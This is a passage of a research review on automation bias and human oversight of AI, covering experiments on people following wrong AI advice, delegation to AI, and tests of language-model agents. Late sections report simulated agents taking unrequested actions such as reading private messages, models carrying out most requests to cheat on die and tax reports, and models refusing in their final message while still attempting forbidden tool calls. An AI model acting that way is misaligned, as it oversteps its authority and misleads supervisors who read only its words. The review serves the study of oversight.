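The usual way of counting both errors goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). In its experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of the students also had a computer that told them which button to press and when. The experimenters told them that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events that needed a response, the computer gave the right instruction for 88, no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for six.

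In Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students followed the computer's wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They missed 41% of the events that the computer did not flag, while students without a computer missed 3% of the same events.

The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events where the computer was right and lost about six on those where it failed. On these figures, the computer is worth having unless a mistake on the events where it fails does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the others.

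The students guessed on average that 18% of the computer's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%, but they mostly followed the wrong ones anyway. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports similar behavior among pilots in a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

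### A biased hiring assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant that consistently prefers one racial group, which is closer to a misaligned objective than a one-off wrong instruction in a cockpit. They recruited 528 people online in the United States to choose job candidates for interview, and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst to housekeeper and usher.

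Each screen showed a job description and five résumés. Two belonged to white men, two to men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and one to a candidate who clearly lacked the qualifications. Names and club memberships signalled race. In ratings the researchers had collected from other people, the four qualified candidates scored about the same. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

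Everyone made the first choice without AI and the next three with recommendations the researchers had written. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each group. Moderately biased ones favored a group about as strongly as three real language models had favored white candidates in a simulation. Severely biased ones named both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant picked more white candidates than non-white ones.

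| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they chose at rates statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they agreed with it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and slightly less often for low-status ones.

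The 90% figure somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because about half of the participants would have favored the recommended group anyway. For high-status jobs, severe bias for white candidates raised the figure from 49% to 90%, which is 81% of the way to complete agreement. The same calculation also gives 81% for severe bias in the other direction, and 67% and 74% for low-status jobs. By this rough measure, between two thirds and four fifths of the bias remained after human review.

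A low opinion of the AI did little to protect people from its bias. Among people who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against white candidates still cut the chance of favoring white candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." This suggests that misaligned objectives in general would be hard to catch, since few resemble a prejudice that people have learned to look for.

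Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others afterwards. The test measures how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. The university reported that bias dropped 13% when the test came first, but the evidence is weak. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The estimate also pools choices made with and without biased advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist the AI's advice.

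The experiment has other limits. Participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and their choices did not affect real hiring. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials, so some were probably not reading very carefully, though the researchers discarded those trials. Professional recruiters might do better, although participants with more hiring experience did not. The AI was only a set of prepared recommendations, so it could not explain its choices or argue for them.

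More importantly, the candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. People could reasonably use its advice to break a tie. They might have resisted a system that preferred visibly weaker candidates, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Doctors and cadets

Medical studies suggest that experts resist wrong advice better than novices do, but can still be misled by it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

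*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reported what looks like a much lower rate for pathology. In the study, 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), a participant who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also on that side.

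This 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that experts followed must be higher. On the other hand, the advice may not have caused some of the 38 changes, because pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary a good deal anyway and nobody repeated the task without AI.

The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth by two or three percentage points on average. But it moved them from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side 29 times and in the other direction 38 times, which shows that average accuracy can improve without improving the decisions that depend on it.

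The main figures in the military comparison have a similar problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The public sample came from a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn had reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

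In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The trials counted again appear to include those with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and background in AI. These rates leave out cases where the AI confirmed a person's wrong first answer.

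Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military training made the difference. It may have, but the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were far better at the task to begin with. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

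Both groups switched about as often for the human analyst as for the AI. Some of what researchers count as automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to listen to a colleague.

Kahn and colleagues also found that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. The design implies that half of the advice was correct, so people would have "rejected" about nine in ten correct recommendations. That makes sense only if the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it.

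### Why follow rates differ so much

The 1,372 people in the experiments Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* were at the other extreme from the cadets. They could consult an AI assistant while working on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. When the assistant's reasoning was faulty, they accepted it 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

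The range is so wide partly because some errors are easier to see than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The source table was on the screen, and the researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen, which required understanding what the number was supposed to measure. The follow rate was therefore 18% for misspelt numbers and 69% for definition errors. Each figure is based on only a few tables, but the gap is very large.

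The loan model's mistakes are among the harder ones, because an officer who checks the file will find that the photographer did pay late.

The effort of correcting an error also matters, though less than some summaries suggest. Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the result as evidence that people let more errors through when correcting them takes work, but the effect was small, and the same workers also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers who only had to click "incorrect". Extra effort discourages both right and wrong rejections, so whether it does harm depends on which is worse, accepting a wrong figure or rejecting a correct one.

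Workers with a favorable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The pathologists abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice 19 times with a ten-second countdown and 19 times without it. But in these cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Time pressure also made them move further towards the AI's estimate in general, though more experienced pathologists moved less.

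Some studies find hardly any automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own field, as they did in all four studies that did not find it. Most of the studies that found a strong effect used crowd workers or gave experts an unfamiliar task, such as labelling the topics of medical articles. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no reason to try hard.

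This is a fair criticism of much of the laboratory evidence, including the hiring experiment. It doesn't explain the errors of the radiologists reading mammograms or the pilots flying a simulator. Many real reviewers are also not very motivated. A loan officer with 300 refusals to clear in a morning, for example, may work more like a crowd worker than like a pathologist.

The effect of high stakes is the hardest to study, because experimenters cannot let participants' mistakes seriously harm real applicants. Small payments do not seem to help much. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers and saw no meaningful change. When Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them how they were doing, performance changed overall, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding airline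 pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, although careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

### Attempts to fix it

The obvious remedies did poorly in an early test. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, and counted how often they followed wrong instructions and how often they missed events when the computer was silent. A second crew member did not significantly reduce either kind of error. That person was also solving multiplication problems throughout, so a colleague with nothing else to do might be more useful, though few offices have one. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction did not significantly reduce the errors either, nor did telling students during training that they must verify. Explaining automation bias helped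 somewhat. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the computer was silent.

Another approach is to show people a model's arguments for both possible answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them read these arguments before discussing each question with the model. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. When a model is right three times out of four, a small loss of accuracy on the questions it gets right can cancel a larger gain on the rest.

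In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research the model's answers online. This made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The model also gave some participants step-by-step guidance on checking its claims, but this brought no overall improvement.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed their own view first used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately. This may partly explain the low rates for the cadets, who also had to answer before the advice appeared. But it is no guarantee. The pathologists had also made their own estimates first, though two weeks earlier, and their final answers still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for their own. Deciding first also requires people to do the whole job themselves, which removes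 most of the reason for buying the system.

Explanations have a mixed record. Some studies in the same survey found that describing a model's training data and known biases made people less likely to over-trust it, while others found that the description added reading without helping. An explanation is least likely to help when the model's objective is wrong. If the loan model's output lists two late payments as the reason for refusing the photographer, that explanation is true and relevant, and it will probably make the officer more willing to sign.

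Developers can also have the AI withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 study with clinicians, found both the benefit and the drawback named in its title. The added false negatives resemble omission errors, in which people miss a problem after the machine has stayed silent. The method relies on the system being less certain when it is wrong. A model that accurately predicts the wrong thing would still be confident, so it would refuse the photographers instead of withholding its advice.

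### One-off mistakes and consistent bias

In nearly all of these experiments, a careful person could have found each mistake on its own, such as a false fire warning or a misspelt number, because it contradicted something they could see or work out. People would probably follow advice from an AI with a misaligned objective more often than people followed the wrong advice in these experiments, because the AI's individual outputs may all look reasonable.

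The hiring experiment is the main exception, but its participants had a difficult job. An unbiased system that picks two of four equally good candidates at random will pick both white candidates one time in six, so a participant who saw this once had little reason to suspect bias. The odds against it happening five times in a row by chance are 7,775 to 1, but each participant saw only one severely biased screen and one moderately biased one. The experiment therefore measured whether people can spot a bias from one or two cases, not whether they would notice it after a month of work.

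Reviewers may not become more careful after an AI gives them wrong answers. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures wrong for half of their workers and right for the other half. This had no meaningful effect on how carefully the workers checked the next seven. They received no feedback, so many may not have realised that the first figures were wrong, but reviewers of loan refusals don't get much feedback either.

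Counting refusals works better here than reading them. A bank that tallied its refusals by occupation could quickly notice the refused photographers, even if officers had approved every refusal, because a consistent bias would show up in the totals. The tally would work equally well on automatic refusals. But somebody has to choose the right category to count, and the bank's form may not have a box for seasonal income.

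## Experiments that vary how much the machine may do

In the experiments on wrong advice, people always made the final decision. Other researchers have kept the task much the same and varied how much of it the machine does, which is closer to comparing the bank in January with the bank in June.

### When the automation breaks down

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The degree is higher when a machine takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

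The experiments measured their results in many different units, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results to rankings and calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment. Tau is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
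| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance when the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence for these two results is stronger than the evidence that more automation reduced workload and awareness. The drop in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and awareness fell in only five of the eleven experiments.

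Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is. A tau of −0.34 could mean that people took a second longer to respond or that they lost the aircraft. A designer therefore can't use these figures to work out whether the gains on ordinary days outweigh the losses on bad ones.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments comparing a machine that only helped people analyse a situation with one that also helped them choose what to do. The pattern was much stronger in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggest that people keep track of the situation when they choose each action themselves, but stop doing so when the machine chooses for them.

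This boundary comes before the one between advising and acting, because a machine crosses it when it recommends an action. The loan model crosses it in January, when it shows the officer the word "refuse" as well as a score. If Onnasch and colleagues are right, a bank that wants its officers to stay alert should show them the model's analysis but not its recommendation.

But the evidence for the boundary is thin. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch ran both with Dietrich Manzey, another of the four authors, and a colleague.

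The failure in these experiments also differs from misalignment. The automation stopped working and people had to do the job by hand, as if the bank's scoring server had gone down and officers had to read the files unaided. A model with a misaligned objective keeps running, so people get no signal to take over.

### A dispute about nuclear operators

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results apply to complex workplaces, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind. They tested this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with expert crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computerised system guided the crews through test procedures, with three degrees of automation and a manual version for comparison. More automation did not make the crews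 worse at handling failures, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their best point is that the automation never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working, and a working assistant may well be more useful in an emergency if it does more. They also objected that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the model.

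The reply is a persuasive defence against this experiment, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about experts. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is open. Neither side has tested an assistant that runs smoothly while steering the crew towards the wrong goal.

### Accuracy with and without a human decider

A larger body of work compares how well people and AI do alone and together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Comparing the combination with the AI alone is therefore close to comparing an AI that advises with one that acts.

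They report differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which one was better. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI to decide (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both:

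| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When a human made the final decision, there were four more mistakes per hundred hotel reviews but 17 fewer per hundred birds than when the AI decided alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference on average.

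The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), such as approving or refusing a loan. They seemed to gain when people wrote or drew something (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance.

AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so there are presumably more tasks now where leaving the decision to a human lowers accuracy. But accuracy depends on what the tester counts as a right answer. The loan model might beat any officer at predicting whether borrowers pay on time in their first year, but do worse than the officers at predicting whether borrowers repay in full. A bank that tested only first-year payments would conclude that its officers were lowering accuracy, and would remove the people best placed to notice that the model had the wrong goal.

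Whichever performs better on average can still perform worse on the cases that matter here. A model may do better than officers on salaried applicants but worse on photographers, and the average would mostly reflect the salaried applicants.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimistic average partly reflects how researchers set up the experiments. In the 74 papers behind that average, studies typically lasted one session and gave no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback, in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people received both feedback and AI explanations, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse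 (*g* = −0.31).

This account is plausible, but none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and the uncertainty range of the estimate for feedback with explanations includes zero. Even if the account is correct, it would help lenders little because they rarely get such feedback.

People and AI can also be combined without either reviewing the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of professionals and AI models did better than professionals or models alone. The mixed groups did better because people and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This works only if the people reach their own diagnoses first.

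### Advice to cheat

In the experiments described so far, the machine affected how well people did a task. Two sets of experiments on dishonesty, which share some researchers, test whether it also changes what people are willing to do.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues paid 367 people to write advice for someone who would roll a die and report the result. Some writers earned a bonus if the reader reported honestly, others if the reader reported a six. The researchers trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on each kind of advice and had it write more. They then recruited 1,817 new participants, gave most of them advice written by a person or by the model, and had them all roll a die in private. Reporting a one was worth 50p and reporting a six £3, though only a tenth of the participants were paid for their roll.

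Honest reports of die rolls would average 3.5. People who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them were lying. After AI advice to cheat, the average was 4.59, so the excess over the honest average more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09. The share of sixes rose from 21% to 32%. Chance alone would give 17%.

AI advice to be honest had no detectable effect (4.00), so an adviser that encourages cheating can do harm that one encouraging honesty does not undo. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to cheat did not reduce cheating (4.61), and human advice to cheat had the same effect as the AI's (4.58). Participants who had not been told the source could not tell AI advice from human advice, guessing correctly 401 times out of 803.

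Advice to cheat also made lying seem more common and easier to justify. Participants still put most of the responsibility for their report on themselves.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

The second set of experiments, from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), had people hand the reporting itself to a machine. In the first study, 597 participants earned one to six cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

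| Who reports | What the participant chooses | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | 95% |
| Program that follows rules | The number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Program trained on examples | One of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
| Program given a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

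A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of giving the order. Someone writing rules has to tell the program to report a two as a six, while someone turning a dial towards profit never has to mention lying. Similarly, a manager at the bank who would never write "refuse seasonal workers" might happily tell an agent to minimise late payments.

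The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would look honest 14% of the time. Some participants may also have thought a middle setting was a sensible compromise. The main findings held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers, and the dial results held with different labels, but careless settings would inflate those results too. The drop from 95% to 75% is smaller but more convincing, because participants had to enter each false number themselves.

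In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. The researchers paid 975 people to follow the instructions and gave the same instructions to language models, and the two groups differed in how often they obeyed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

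A fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax report. Participants declared their earnings from a sorting task, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Here people did want slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. They intended machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing.

Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. In the die task, 55 of the instructions written for machines asked for full cheating. People obeying at the human rates would carry out 14 to 22 of them, and a model that obeys 98% of such requests would carry out 54.

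Warnings generally reduced the models' obedience. In the die task, every model except GPT-4 still cheated in most cases after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax task, a similar reminder at the end of the user's request made every model except Llama mostly honest. The most effective warning in both tasks was a sentence at the end of the user's request forbidding that particular kind of false report. A company would have to write such a sentence for every kind of cheating it could think of. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

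The two sets of experiments can't settle whether advice or delegation corrupts people more, because Leib and colleagues let people roll in private, whereas Köbis and colleagues showed the rolls on a screen, which tends to make people more honest. But delegation clearly introduces a problem missing from the loan calculation, which used the same rate of wrongful refusals, 4% of applicants, in both January and June. If managers give vaguer and greedier instructions when a machine will carry them out, delegation raises both the share of outputs that are harmful and the share that take effect.

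Strictly speaking, much of this is misuse rather than misalignment, because the machine does what its user wants and the loss falls on the researchers or the Red Cross. The dial is closer to misalignment, because the user leaves the method to the machine and may not think much about it.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where players risk losing their money unless the group contributes enough. Delegating to humans can also make people behave worse. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who could choose a human agent to share money on their behalf tended to pick agents who gave away the least.

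### Supervising an agent that goes too far

An experiment from August 2026 comes closest to how people now use agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *out-of-authorization actions*, which the assistant could take but nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

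One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the actions that a language model had flagged. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve everything | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
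| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions carried out, per person | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Few necessary actions were blocked in any group. People who had to review every action let 94.1% of the necessary ones through, and those with a screening model let through 96.9%, so on average each person lost less than one of the eleven necessary actions. In the third group, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 necessary actions, and participants may have denied a few more when asked. Yan reports that completion stayed high in all three groups.

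By this measure the reviewers in the first group were quite good, though they still let through two in five overreaching actions. They were ten times as likely to block an overreaching action as a necessary one, well above the factor of 4.9 at which review became worthwhile in the earlier priced example.

The result for people's own rules was weak because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the assistant did ask, these participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Some of this gap may be due to selection, because people who wrote "never" were not asked. But selection can't explain the weak overall result, which includes the actions that the "never" rules blocked.

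Private information is the clearest case. Every attempt to read it was overreach, so choosing "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any legitimate access, but only ten of 35 people chose it.

The second group shows how much protection can be lost when people decide what to approve. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. It also flagged three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have prevented about 3.2 more overreaching actions per person than human approval did, but also about 2.7 more useful ones. Whether that would be better depends on whether missing a flight is worse than having a stranger's program read one's messages.

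Some of the overreach was harmless. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved and some people would have welcomed. Excluding this call, approval rates fall to 32% in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% in the third, so the groups stay in the same order.

The study was small and had no real stakes. Recruitment also stopped being random towards the end, when Yan added people only to the group writing their own rules. Among people recruited earlier, the gap between writing rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, writing rules remained reliably worse than approving everything, but not reliably worse than using the screening model.

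### Machines with the wrong goal

Few of these experiments gave the machine a misaligned objective of its own. In most, it broke down, made scattered errors or did what people told it to. Yan's assistant came closest to having such an objective because it overstepped without anyone's encouragement, but its seven actions were scripted and served no common purpose. It bought insurance, deleted an old timesheet and read bank transactions, much as an overeager assistant might.

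An agent that pursued, say, sales commissions would instead keep offering small extras like the $12 travel insurance, which 35% of people accepted when they had to approve every action. If it offered ten such extras and people accepted each at that rate, the average user would buy three or four. A person who judged each offer separately might never notice that they all benefited the same party. The agent could also learn which wording people approve, which a scripted agent can't do.

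The experiments were also too short to show how long a fault lasts. Yan's participants finished in about eleven minutes, and most of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled took a single session. In the loan example, the delay before anyone fixed the model mattered far more than the officers' power to say no. To measure that delay, researchers would have to give two groups the same misaligned model for months, let it act in one group and advise in the other, and record when someone first complains.

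## Tests of language models in conversation and with tools

A scoring model runs the same calculation whether it advises or acts, so the loan arithmetic could use the same error rate for both. If a language model produces misaligned outputs more often when it has tools, that arithmetic underestimates the harm from acting.

A small increase in the misaligned share when models use tools could make advising cheaper than acting. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, advising cost $390,000 more than acting when reviewers were careless. If tools raised the misaligned share from 2% to 3%, acting would cost another $500,000, so advising would be cheaper despite the careless reviewers.

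Researchers test for such a difference by giving a model the same request twice, once in conversation and once with tools. The request might be for private details from patients' files. In conversation, the model can only write a reply, and researchers record whether the reply is a refusal. In the other version, the model also receives descriptions of tools, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. It uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a structured line that names the tool and its inputs, which software then executes. Researchers usually score the calls by fixed rules, such as counting any call that requests protected health data as unsafe. They score the text separately, because a model can write that it won't help and still make the call.

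Most of these tests use harmful requests, so they measure how well a model resists misuse. This is only indirect evidence about a model whose own goal is wrong.

### Refusing in words only

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on requests in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They call a run a *gap* case if the model's final message refuses the request and reveals no private data, but the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call. They also varied the standing instructions. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one encouraged it to use tools freely.

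With the safety instructions, 219 gap cases remained, spread over all six models, or about 5% of roughly 4,500 runs. Among the runs where the model refused in text, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, all of which would have looked safe to a supervisor who read only its final messages, but it attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%).

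Some gap cases are less serious than they sound. The final message comes after all the tool calls, so a model may have opened a file it should have left alone and then withheld the contents. In most hospitals that is still a breach of confidentiality, but a smaller one than sending the file to a stranger.

Gap cases are also a minority of the failures. With the safety instructions, the models attempted forbidden calls in just over a third of runs on average, and only about one in seven of those runs ended with a clean refusal. In the rest, the model either didn't refuse or revealed private data.

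Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Much of this advantage came from acting less often, since Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. When the models did use tools, all six avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of those runs.

In some runs, software blocked the forbidden calls. The models leaked less private data in these runs but attempted the calls about as often as they did without blocking, though the study could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points. In terms of the loan formula, blocking lowered *f*, the share of bad outputs that take effect, and had no visible effect on *m*, the share of outputs that are bad.

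Cartagena and Teixeira scored text and tool calls from the same runs. Their results show that a written refusal is a poor guide to what a model has done. Because every run had tools, the results can't show whether tools make a model behave worse.

### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests models in separate conversations with and without tools. It uses 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, in sets of three: a plain chat request, a matching request with tools, and a matching request with tools and a more insistent user. The main measure is how often a model made an unsafe tool call when it had refused the matching harmful request in chat. Across five open models from 2024 and 2025, this rate ranged from 10% to 52% for ordinary requests and was as high as 66% when the user was more insistent.

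| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The first two columns of figures are less alarming than the last two. Qwen did much worse with tools and Llama slightly worse, but the other three models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The comparison is rough, because a chat reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless to a criminal, and a model with tools may write something harmful without calling any of them. But the main measure leaves out every request where the model helped in chat and then did nothing unsafe with tools, so a model that refuses inconsistently would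 show a gap even if tools made no difference.

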